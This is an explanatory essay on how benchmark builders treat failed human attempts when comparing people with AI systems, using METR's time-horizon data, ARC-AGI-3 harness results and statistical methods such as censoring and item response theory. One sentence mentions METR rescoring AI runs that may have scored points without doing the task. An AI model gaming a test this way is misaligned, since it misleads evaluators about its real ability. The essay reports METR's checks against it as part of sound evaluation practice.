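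They also warned that this might not hold for the next year's AI systems. If measured times are too short and estimated times are too long, a system that moves from the measured tasks to the estimated ones will appear to improve faster than it really does. If METR had measured every task, survivorship bias would instead make the system appear to improve more slowly than it really does.

Two METR researchers replied to the post. Thomas Kwa wrote that he wished they had baselines for all the tasks, but that METR had already spent over $150,000 collecting baselines. Megan Kinniment wrote that METR was most confident that there was some kind of exponential trend, less confident in the exact doubling time, less still in the horizons of individual systems, and least confident about how far the results apply to real software work.

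### What makes ratings too long?

Besides exaggerated estimates, a lack of context can lengthen ratings, and METR says its task lengths are probably too long because the participants lacked context. They are too long for an experienced employee, but they are supposed to describe newcomers to a project, so the lack of context doesn't make up for the missing failures.

Random errors do make the tasks with the longest ratings look longer than they are. Suppose a suite includes 100 tasks that each take eight hours, and METR's estimates are right on average but vary as much as its analysis found. About ten of these tasks would get an estimate above 30 hours. Another ten or so would get an estimate of about two hours or less, but they would blend in with the many tasks that really are that short. Many of the tasks rated above 30 hours would therefore be shorter than their ratings. An AI system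 that can do eight-hour tasks would solve some of them, which would make its measured horizon too long.

Unlike survivorship bias, random error shrinks with more successful attempts. With one successful attempt, the rating has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of the typical successful time. With three, that factor falls to 1.8.

METR tested how much random errors matter in two ways. First, it lowered every rating above eight hours to exactly eight. The horizons of recent AI systems fell by 10–15%, and some remained above eight hours even though no task was still rated longer than that. METR takes this as a sign that wildly exaggerated ratings don't produce the long horizons. But a horizon above the longest rating is an extrapolation from the fitted curve, and the cap doesn't correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task rated at six.

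The second method is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the ratings, but it is easy to add more and see what happens:

1. METR multiplied each task length by a random factor. The factors varied more for estimated lengths than for measured ones, and less for tasks with several successful attempts.
2. It recalculated the horizons, and repeated this with 200 randomly altered sets of ratings for each amount of added error.
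3. It fitted a curve to show how the horizon rises as the errors grow, and followed the curve backwards to the point where there would be none.

The correction lowered the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a 36% reduction. After trying several variants of the method, METR concluded that a correction might reduce the horizons of the strongest systems by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

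The range is wide because the simulations gave very different results. When METR added about as much error as it thought the ratings already contained, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. The method also assumes that the estimates are right on average. If they are consistently too high or too low, adding random errors won't reveal the bias.

### Which bias is larger?

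METR's March 2026 analysis does not include failed attempts. It lists adding them among the improvements that would have required changes too large for that analysis. METR (2026) had already said in January that measured task lengths would increase if it treated a failure after a given number of hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that.

Using METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts raised AI systems' time horizons by 28–47%. The result deserves some caution because it comes from an independent analysis posted on a forum, with nearly all of its code written by AI, but the change is in the direction METR predicted.

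In a rough calculation, cutting the horizon by 30% for random errors and then raising it by 28–47% for failures leaves it between 10% lower and 3% higher than METR's figure. But if the cut for random errors can be anywhere from 0 to 60%, the combined result ranges from about half to almost one and a half times METR's figure, so the biases may not cancel. The corrections may also overlap, since both change the ratings of the same hard tasks.

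The estimated rate of progress seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if all human times were wrong in the same direction by about as much as times differ between people.

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger participants, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might change the doubling time. The hardest tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, even if everyone succeeded. This would add to the effect of survivorship bias and make AI progress look slower than it is.

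### The shortage of measured times on long tasks

In its original suite, METR had measured human times for six of the 14 tasks rated at eight hours or more (43%). In the enlarged suite, it has them for only five of 31 (16%).

Even the lengths of those five tasks may not be based on how long successful people took. Kwa and colleagues describe six RE-Bench tasks to which METR assigned a length of eight hours, the time limit. The enlarged suite contains five RE-Bench tasks. In both versions, the number of RE-Bench tasks matches the number of long tasks with "measured" times, so these are probably the same tasks. If so, METR has no task of eight hours or more whose length comes from timing people until they succeeded.

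The eight-hour limit would also produce this result. If attempts end after eight hours, no successful attempt can take longer, so any rating above eight hours must come from an estimate.

The shortage hardly mattered for early AI systems, because they failed nearly all of the long tasks and their horizons depended on shorter tasks that people had often solved. METR found that random errors in task lengths had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and nearly all ratings in that range are estimates. METR (2026) reported that same month that the best systems could solve almost all of the tasks, even in the enlarged suite. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

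Harder tasks make the suite useful again for strong systems, but rating those tasks remains a problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

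Timing people on such tasks would take a lot of time. METR would need about nine attempts, or up to 270 hours of work, to get three successes on a 30-hour task that one person in three can solve. Ten such tasks could take 2,700 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study combined.

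## What happens when human failures are counted as AI failures are?

METR ignores human failures when it rates a task's length, but an AI system's failures lower its time horizon. Kwa and colleagues also scored people the way they score AI systems, by fitting the same kind of curve to the participants' successes and failures, and got a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours.

They had expected a human horizon of about eight hours, because METR paid participants for up to eight hours per task, and someone with eight hours should complete an eight-hour task about half the time. At face value, the lower figure means that AI systems have already overtaken people. The same study puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would be eight times the human one.

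Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low and warn against comparing it directly with AI systems' horizons. They think many of the failures came from METR's payment scheme, which rewarded people for moving on.

Eight hours was probably too much to expect, though, because the human horizon depends on METR's task lengths, and survivorship bias makes those too short for long tasks. In the rough model from the previous section, a task that half of people finish within eight hours is rated at 4.3 hours, so the measured horizon would have been about 4.3 hours even if every participant had worked the full eight. For the model to give 1.5 hours, everyone would have to stop after about 2.8 hours.

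### Are people unreliable on long tasks?

Another possibility is that people really do fail at many long tasks. Epoch AI considers this objection to its own argument in an essay on why AI systems with one-hour horizons haven't automated more work. The essay's explanation is partly that a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. At 80% reliability, the best system's horizon fell from an hour to about 15 minutes, and at 99% it would be under a minute if METR's curve holds that far. The objection is that METR's participants weren't reliable either, since they succeeded at nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of one-hour tasks.

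Epoch AI largely dismisses this objection by accepting METR's explanation of the failures. But that explanation is enough only if the causes METR lists account for a very large share of the failures. If people succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, excluding half of their failures raises the success rate to 67%. Reaching 80% would mean excluding three-quarters of them, and reaching 99% would mean excluding nearly all. METR repeated in January 2026 that participants often failed for irrelevant reasons, but again gave no percentage.

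Epoch AI is right that a 50% horizon is weak evidence of reliable work, but METR's data don't show that people would be reliable under the same conditions. The data also don't show that people are unreliable in ordinary jobs, where they can usually ask a colleague or correct a mistake after handing in the work.

### How quickly does human success fall?

The human horizon is a single point on a curve, and the rest of the curve looks different for people and AI systems. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying material:

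p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the task length squares the chance of success.

People did much better on long tasks than this formula predicts. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, they should succeed at 25% of three-hour tasks, 6% of six-hour tasks and 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. In METR's data, they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord gives the prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but that is a slip, because it halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it. The real gap is larger than he says.)

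In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a new analysis of METR's data persuaded him that it was wrong for AI systems too. The replacement adds a number k to the formula:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the old formula. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as tasks get longer. The estimates of k are about 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people. If both had a horizon of 1.5 hours, the formula would give these success rates:

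| Task length | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI systems (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% | 83% | 74% |
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 6 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 12 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A person therefore does worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than an AI system with the same horizon.

Ord suggests people may be better at noticing and correcting their earlier mistakes. But he points out that the human curve combines people of different abilities, which would flatten it even if each person had a constant risk of failure. Suppose half the participants have a half-life of 27 minutes and the other half have one of ten hours. Together they succeed at 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and 22% of 12-hour tasks, as in the last column. The first group could be people working outside their field, so METR's poor matches between people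 and tasks might account for the whole shape of the curve. Each AI system has its own curve, so differences in ability between systems don't flatten it.

We can also use the human curve to estimate roughly how many failures METR's explanation would need to account for. On tasks rated at 4.3 hours, people have a 36% chance of success under the formula. Excluding about 44% of the failures would raise that to 50%, which is what people should achieve if they all used their eight hours. A "substantial fraction" could well be that large. METR would have to exclude about 62% of the failures on eight-hour tasks to get a human horizon of eight hours.

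### AI systems give up too

If METR can excuse people for giving up, it seems fair to ask whether AI systems deserve the same excuse. Kwa and colleagues read through samples of failed runs by two OpenAI models, an older GPT-4 and the newer o1, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
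| Premature abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Half of o1's sampled failures were premature abandonment, and all of them counted against it. This category includes runs in which the system submitted a nonsensical answer partway through or submitted a solution without checking it. Often the system hadn't yet looked at all the code or information it needed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that o1 may have abandoned more tasks because the tasks it failed were harder, or because of some quirk of the model.

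Excusing these failures would make a big difference. If METR dropped half of o1's failures at every task length, its odds of success would double. With METR's average value of 0.6 for β, the steepness of the curve, o1's horizon would rise from 39 minutes to about 87. Dropping half of the human failures would raise the human horizon from 1.5 hours to about 5.2, using the curve with k = 0.37. The size of the human lead then depends on who gets the excuse:

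| | Count all human failures | Drop half of human failures |
|---|---|---|
| Count all of o1's failures | People lead by a factor of 2.3 | People lead by a factor of 8 |
| Drop half of o1's failures | Roughly equal | People lead by a factor of 3.6 |

These factors are approximate because they rest on 32 sampled runs and an assumed share of excusable human failures. Even so, a one-sided rule can distort the comparison. Excusing only human failures makes people's lead more than twice as large as it is when both sides are excused, and excusing only o1's failures makes the lead disappear.

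Treating some of these cases differently is reasonable because METR wants to know whether an AI system can carry out a task on its own, which includes recognising when the work is finished. A system that submits an unchecked script has failed at part of what METR is testing. A contractor who leaves for a better-paid task usually knows that the script isn't finished, so leaving is weak evidence about their skill.

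This reason doesn't cover every human failure that METR leaves out. A contractor who thinks the script is finished and submits it without testing it has made the same mistake as o1. Any comparison of the two that counts this mistake against o1 should also count it against the contractor.

### Which failures does METR repair?

AI systems also get some allowances. METR says that it now first tests each new model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses the software that connects the model to its tools and makes changes to prevent "spurious failures". It then runs the model six times on each real task and restarts runs when the equipment breaks. In the original study, METR used different software for o1 because the model seemed to struggle with tools and feedback in the usual setup.

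METR's two sets of rules compare as follows:

| Cause of failure | People, when METR rates a task | AI systems, when METR measures a horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Leaves the attempt out | Restarts the run |
| Giving up early | Leaves the attempt out | Counts a failure |
| Missing field knowledge | Leaves the attempt out | Counts a failure |
| Trouble with the tools | Leaves failures out, but includes the time that successful people lost | Adjusts the setup on practice tasks |
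| Running out of time or budget | Leaves the attempt out | Checks whether the model had a large enough budget |

METR also checks both human and AI runs for cheating. It reviews runs in which an AI system may have scored points without doing the task, and rescores them where necessary.

The case for equal treatment is clearest for technical faults, because a crash doesn't reflect the ability of the person or the AI system. Trouble with the tools should also get equal treatment. AI systems may have an advantage here, because METR adjusts the setup to suit the model, whereas its human participants had to work out how to submit while being timed.

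Failures caused by missing knowledge are harder to treat equally because METR can choose a different person for each task but tests the same AI system on all of them. If METR is comparing the AI with a suitable specialist for each task, it should exclude a machine-learning engineer's failure on a cybersecurity task. If it is comparing the AI with one person who attempts the whole suite, it should count that failure, and few people would do well.

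### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, offers a way to think about these excuses by distinguishing competence, which is what a person, animal or machine knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does when tested. The two can differ because of limits that have little to do with the ability in question. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But in experiments they stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they know something about gravity.

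Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- Give the machine the same limits as people. Image-recognition systems can be fooled by changes to a picture that are too small for people to see. When researchers made the systems look through a simulated retina, the changes needed to fool them became large enough to fool people too.
- Give people the same limits as the machine. An image-recognition system labelled a pattern of meaningless bars "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd. But the system had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
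- Adapt the test to each side. Researchers who study how rewards affect learning might give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults, because no single reward would motivate all three.

The last approach suits abandonment. A bonus can keep a contractor working, but it doesn't affect o1. METR could instead tell o1 to test its script before submitting it, and give contractors no reason to switch tasks. If both then solved more tasks, some of their earlier failures would have reflected performance rather than competence. If o1 still failed as often, METR would have stronger evidence that o1 couldn't do the work.

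Firestone gives an example of a failure that persisted in this kind of test. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but that could be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Since he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it's more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly. Researchers accept that a person can fail despite being competent or succeed without being competent, but with language models they mostly use the distinction to discount successes. Millière and Rathkopf call the resulting error "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a model's failure always shows a missing ability. But some models fail a problem when they have little room for written reasoning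 and solve it when they have more.

The opposite error is to compare machines with an idealised person who never gets bored or careless. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhuman performance by an inflated idea of human competence.

Whether METR makes this mistake depends on how people use its numbers. A task length isn't a score for the participants, so leaving out someone who got bored isn't unfair to AI systems.

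Anyone who claims that people outperform AI systems, or the reverse, should hold both to the same standard. It is unfair to compare people's competence with machines' performance. A company deciding whether to hire METR's contractors on METR's terms or use o1 as it comes should compare performance, counting every failure it would have to deal with. The 1.5-hour human horizon is relevant to that decision. A researcher who wants to know what people and AI systems can do should compare competence, removing avoidable obstacles for both.

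### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The same question arose in September 2026 over an AI model's failures. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's semi-private games with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and passes its moves back.

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse its earlier work. The run with the better score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

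More reasoning didn't make up for the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. In cases solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

OpenAI had made a similar complaint about an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. When OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensed its long conversations, the model solved all six levels.

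It's hard to attribute Astra's missing 37 points to games it couldn't work out, because it recovered most of those points when it could keep more of its earlier work. The 99.9% score measures Astra together with the adapter, so it isn't simply Astra's "true" score. Which score to use depends on the comparison. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%.

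The adapter probably comes closer to a fair comparison with people. The participants in San Francisco could remember what they had tried a few moves earlier. To test people under the same conditions as a model on the Standard harness, the foundation would have to make them forget the game after every move and continue from their own notes.

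## How can failed attempts be used without taking them at face value?

Suppose five programmers attempt the same task with an eight-hour limit. Three solve it, after 3, 4 and 6 hours. The fourth is still working when time runs out, and the fifth leaves after half an hour. A benchmark builder who counts both failures reports a success rate of 60%. One who drops both, as METR does when it rates a task's length, gets a rating of 4.2 hours (the geometric mean of the three successful times), which doesn't reflect the fourth programmer's eight hours of unsuccessful work.

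Builders can do better than either by finding out why attempts failed, and by using statistical methods that take account of what remains unknown.

### Sorting failures by cause

The participant who ran out of time is easier to interpret, because a reviewer only has to check that the person kept working and the machine kept running. The participant who left after half an hour could have done so for many reasons. If the recording shows them answering the phone and never coming back, the exit is a confound and the builder can leave it out. If they read every file, tried two approaches and wrote that they had no idea how to continue, the exit is evidence that the task is hard. If they just closed the window, the reviewer should record the cause as unknown.

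The reviewers need to know the subject well enough to tell a dead end from a promising approach. In METR's test on its own code, Kwa and colleagues had both maintainers and contractors score the solutions. The maintainers' scores correlated with each other at 88–91%, and the contractors' at only 50–60%. The maintainers were also faster, at 3.5 minutes per solution compared with 8. Judging why someone failed is probably harder than judging whether their code works, so unqualified reviewers might agree even less about causes.

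A single reviewer isn't enough, because many cases are debatable. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, had a similar problem when they rated AI companies' safety reports, and their procedure would suit failed attempts too:

1. For most of the tests covered in the reports, two analysts worked separately from a written rubric and noted the evidence for each judgement.
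2. All three authors then met to discuss the disagreements, and took a majority vote on the few they couldn't resolve.
3. They sent the results to the companies, which could object before publication.

In a human baseline, the last step would mean asking participants whether the reviewers had understood why they stopped.

The builder should also report how often the reviewers agreed before they met. Raw agreement can be misleading. If two reviewers each blame difficulty for 80% of the failures, they will agree on 68% of cases even if they assign the labels at random (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

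κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these reviewers agree on 84% of cases, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

METR has published this kind of sorting for AI runs but not for human attempts. Its staff watched 50 human recordings to see how people spent their time. If they had watched a random sample of 50 failed attempts instead, they could have estimated the share of irrelevant failures to within about 14 percentage points, rather than calling it a "substantial fraction."

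### Setting limits on the success rate

When the cause of a failure stays unknown, the builder can calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates. With N attempts, S successes and U unknown outcomes, these are S/N and (S + U)/N. In the example, the rate is 60% if the person who left would have failed anyway, and 80% if they would have succeeded.

Dropping that attempt gives three successes out of four, or 75%. This assumes that people who leave would have succeeded as often as people who stay. If people are more likely to leave when they are struggling, the true figure is below 75%.

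The limits also depend on the question. The participant who ran out of time counts as a failure here because the question is how many people solve the task within eight hours. If the builder wants to know how many would solve it eventually, that participant's outcome is unknown too, and the upper limit rises to 100%.

LeGris and colleagues used this method for the people who dropped out of H-ARC. It works with any number of attempts, but the limits account only for the unknown outcomes, not for chance in who took part. With five participants, chance matters much more, since three successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from 15% to 95%. With 500 participants and the same proportions, the error from chance shrinks to about 4 points, while the limits are still 20 points apart. The builder would then learn more by contacting the people who left than by recruiting new participants.

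### Using the hours spent on unfinished attempts

The success rate counts a failure after eight hours the same as a failure after half an hour. The builder can use the difference by treating both attempts as censored. We know only that one person would have needed more than eight hours and the other more than half an hour. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive.

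Let f(t) be the probability density of solving the task at time t, and let S(t) be the survival probability, the chance of still not having solved it by time t. Each success contributes f(t) to the likelihood, and each censored attempt contributes S(t):

L = f(3) × f(4) × f(6) × S(8) × S(0.5)

The simplest assumption is that people who are still working solve the task at a constant rate of λ per hour. Then S(t) = e^(−λt) and f(t) = λe^(−λt), and the likelihood becomes

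L = λ³ × e^(−21.5λ)

The 21.5 is the total hours all five people worked. The likelihood is highest when λ = 3/21.5, which gives a mean solving time of 21.5/3, or about 7.2 hours. So under this assumption, the builder only has to divide the total hours by the number of successes to estimate the mean solving time.

| Attempts included | Hours worked | Successes | Estimated mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
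| All five | 21.5 | 3 | 7.2 hours |
| All but the half-hour exit | 21 | 3 | 7.0 hours |
| All but the eight-hour attempt | 13.5 | 3 | 4.5 hours |
| Successes only | 13 | 3 | 4.3 hours |

The attempt abandoned after half an hour barely affects the result, because half an hour without success is unsurprising whether the task takes four hours on average or ten. But eight hours without success is 3.3 times as likely with an average of ten hours as with an average of four.

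A constant rate is unrealistic, since it implies that people are as likely to finish in the first minute as in any later one. With a log-normal curve and METR's estimate of how much people's times vary, the same five attempts give a median of 5.6 hours. METR's method would give 4.2 hours, so including the failures raises the rating by a third. Nearly all of the increase comes from the eight-hour attempt, and removing the attempt that ended after half an hour changes the median by less than a minute.

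Three successes are too few for a precise answer. With a constant rate, the 95% range for the mean is about 3 to 29 hours, and it would take about eight successes to get within a factor of two. METR averages fewer than four per task. But it has pooled all its tasks to estimate how much people's times vary, and using that estimate in the log-normal version narrows the range for the median to between 2.5 and 12 hours.

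The method also gives a lower limit on the length of tasks that nobody solves. If the mean time to solve a task is m hours, the chance that three people each work on it for eight hours without success is e^(−24/m). That chance is below 5% if m is less than about eight, so the mean is probably longer than eight hours. METR has to estimate the lengths of such tasks, and with this limit it would at least catch estimates that are much too short.

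METR has not published ratings calculated this way, and ErnestScribbler's forum analysis is the closest anyone seems to have come.

### When do censored attempts mislead?

This calculation assumes that people who stop at a given moment would have had the same chance of succeeding as people who carry on. A fixed time limit meets this condition because it applies to everyone, however well they are doing. A random server crash does too, so the lost 30 minutes of work can still count toward the total.

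The early exit matters little only if we can assume that it had nothing to do with the person's progress. That assumption fails if a participant leaves because they can see they are stuck. If the person who left after half an hour would have worked the full eight hours without success, the total rises to 29 hours and the mean to 9.7. If they were instead just about to solve the task, there are four successes in 21.5 hours, and the mean falls to 5.4.

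Some people might never solve the task, however long they worked. Statisticians allow for this by adding a share c of such people to the survival probability:

S(t) = c + (1 − c)e^(−λt)

We can't determine c from the five attempts. The best fit is that everyone would eventually succeed, taking 7.2 hours on average. But the data are only 1.4 times as probable in that case as they would be if a quarter of people would never succeed and the rest took 5.6 hours on average. To distinguish these cases, the builder would have to let people work far beyond eight hours and see whether successes stopped.

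Wrong submissions differ from other failures because someone who submits a faulty script thinks they have finished, so they wouldn't have kept working towards a correct one. Suppose a sixth programmer does this after five hours. Treating the attempt as censored gives a mean of 26.5/3, or 8.8 hours, but that figure would apply only if people always noticed that their script was wrong and kept working.

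It makes more sense to estimate separately how long people take to submit an answer and how often their answers are correct. There are four submissions in 26.5 hours, so if the submission rate is constant, people take 6.6 hours on average to submit, and three of the four submissions are correct. The problem disappears if the grader tells people when they are wrong and lets them try again, because a wrong answer then doesn't end the attempt.

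Differences between people can also distort the curve, and may have distorted METR's human success rates. As faster participants finish, slower ones make up a growing share of those still working, so the group's solving rate falls even if no individual's rate does.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the same problem affects the curves for AI systems. Ord concluded from fitted curves with k below 1 that an AI system's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. But such curves can also arise when the risk is constant or rising within every task, if some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

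To separate the explanations, Zhao looked at how often two runs of an AI system on the same task both succeed. If the tasks differ a lot in difficulty, a system will tend to pass both times or fail both times. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any system in METR's data. METR's older data provides some evidence of a rising risk for five strong models, but this evidence depends on assumptions Zhao couldn't verify. Similar evidence in the newer data disappears when the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times.

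People can't repeat a task in this way because they remember the first attempt. But they can attempt several different tasks, and their results on the others help us interpret a failure on any one of them.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory uses this information. In the common version that *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes, the probability that person i solves task j is

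p = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

Here θ_i is the person's ability, b_j is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same function as in METR's time-horizon formula. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination a_j determines how sharply the task separates stronger people from weaker ones.

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains that statisticians start with rough values for either the abilities or the difficulties, use them to estimate the other, and alternate between the two until the values stabilise.

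If every task has a discrimination of 1, each failure raises a task's estimated difficulty in proportion to the person's chance of solving it. A failure by someone with a 90% chance counts 4.5 times as much as a failure by someone with a 20% chance. A success by a weak participant lowers the estimate more than a success by a strong one.

The five attempts aren't enough to use this method, because they all concern one task. Suppose the participants have also tried many other tasks of average difficulty. The three who succeeded here solved half of those, the one who ran out of time solved 90%, and the one who left early solved 20%. If we take these abilities as known, the results are as follows:

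| Attempts included | Raw success rate | Estimated chance for an average participant |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 60% | 60% |
| All but the half-hour exit | 75% | 68% |
| All but the eight-hour attempt | 75% | 82% |

The raw success rate changes by the same amount whichever failure the builder drops, but the strong participant's failure matters much more in the item response model.

People seem to differ enough for this to be worthwhile. On the evaluation puzzles in H-ARC, the average success rate was 64.2%. If everyone had that chance on each of their five puzzles, 11% of participants would solve them all, and fewer than 1% would solve none. LeGris and colleagues found that 33.8% solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. Dropouts explain part of the gap, since it is easier to get a perfect or a zero score on one or two puzzles. But even if every dropout had tried only one puzzle,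 the expected figures would be about 25% and 10%.

Human baselines rarely have enough attempts to make full use of the method. With n attempts at a task that half of people can solve, and abilities known exactly, the standard error of the difficulty is 2/√n. This table shows the resulting 95% range for an average participant's chance of success:

| Attempts at the task | 95% range around 50% |
|---|---|
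| 4 (typical for METR) | 12% to 88% |
| 10 (typical for H-ARC) | 22% to 78% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |

The true ranges would be wider, because the builder has to estimate the abilities too. The participants also need to have tasks in common. METR tried to match people to tasks in their own fields. If its security specialists and machine-learning engineers never attempt the same tasks, the builder can't tell from the model whether one group is stronger or just had easier tasks.

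Item response theory also assumes that results are independent of each other once ability and difficulty are known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be a problem for AI benchmarks. If a task in a human baseline were missing a file, everyone would fail for the same reason, which would break the assumption, and the item response model would estimate that the task is extremely hard.

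### Who has used these models on benchmarks?

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) fitted an item response model to 26 AI systems' results on METR's 228 tasks. A system's repeated runs on the same task were not independent there either. If they had been, a system should have passed or failed every run on about 60% of the tasks it tried, but it did so on 83%. The model therefore gives less weight to each extra run.

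They also estimated how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, possibly because people spend much of their time on these short tasks reading instructions and working out how to submit. Human success rates might show which of these tasks are harder, but their model uses only the times.

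*BRIDGE* (2026) tries to predict how long tasks take people without collecting new human attempts, because human studies can't keep up with the number of new benchmarks. It estimates difficulty from AI results and converts it to human time using tasks that people have already done. If the recorded times for those tasks come only from successful attempts, the predictions will have the same survivorship bias.

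Psychologists have far more human data for school tests, and *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (2024) uses their methods to compare language models with people in eighth-grade mathematics. Nobody seems to have published an item response analysis of the human attempts at METR's tasks.

### Discounting answers given without effort

An ordinary item response model treats a lack of effort as low ability. In 2006, Steven Wise and Christine DeMars proposed a version for multiple-choice tests that uses response times to separate low effort from low ability. The model handles answers slower than a question's time threshold in the usual way and treats faster ones as guesses, with a 25% chance of being right if there are four options. Since that chance is the same whatever the student's ability or the question's difficulty, these guesses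 don't affect the estimates of either.

For a benchmark task, the result depends heavily on the builder's threshold for a serious attempt. In the example, the average participant's chance is 60% if half an hour counts as serious and 68% if it doesn't, because the exit is then excluded.

A time threshold is easier to set for a school test, because a student who answers a long question in two seconds can't have read it. But a programmer can read the files for a four-hour task in half an hour and correctly conclude that they can't do it. A benchmark builder could set the threshold at the time needed to read the instructions and open the files, which would catch people who left without looking but not those who gave up later out of boredom. The ARC Prize Foundation's rule that a play of *ARC-AGI-3* counts only after more than 30 actions has a similar effect.

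### What does a study need to report?

Readers can't use any of these methods if a study publishes only a success rate or an average time. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. When a test has a human baseline, the standard asks for:

- who the participants were and how the researchers recruited them
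- how well they performed, and how their test differed from the AI model's
- how the researchers elicited their performance, which should cover pay and time limits
- how far the graders agreed, if people graded the answers

Reed and colleagues compared this standard with three reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly. No report met any of the other seven, even partly.

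The Gemini report gave no human scores for its chemistry and biology tests. When Reed and colleagues added scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead of human experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. But on a virology test, the experts took a harder version that required selecting every correct answer, while Gemini had to select only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one, though the questions also differed slightly. Readers who see only the two scores would overestimate Gemini's lead.

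STREAM's checklist doesn't have an item for how human attempts ended. To apply the methods in this section, readers need a table with one row per attempt, including the failures:

| What to record | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Anonymous codes for the participant and the task | To estimate ability and difficulty together |
| Time worked, without breaks, whatever the outcome | To treat unfinished attempts as censored |
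| How the attempt ended, with wrong submissions separate from abandonment | To avoid treating wrong submissions as censored |
| Each reviewer's view of the cause, including "unknown" | To check the sorting and calculate limits |
| The time limit, the pay and whether other tasks were available | To judge whether people had reasons to leave early |
| Whether the builder excluded the attempt, and why | To put it back in and see what changes |

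The builder can publish such a table without revealing the tasks. Zhao, and Nguyen and Fithian, could test METR's assumptions because METR had released the results of individual AI runs. LeGris and colleagues have released all 15,744 submissions from H-ARC, along with the steps people took to reach them, so anyone can fit an item response model to that data without recruiting participants.
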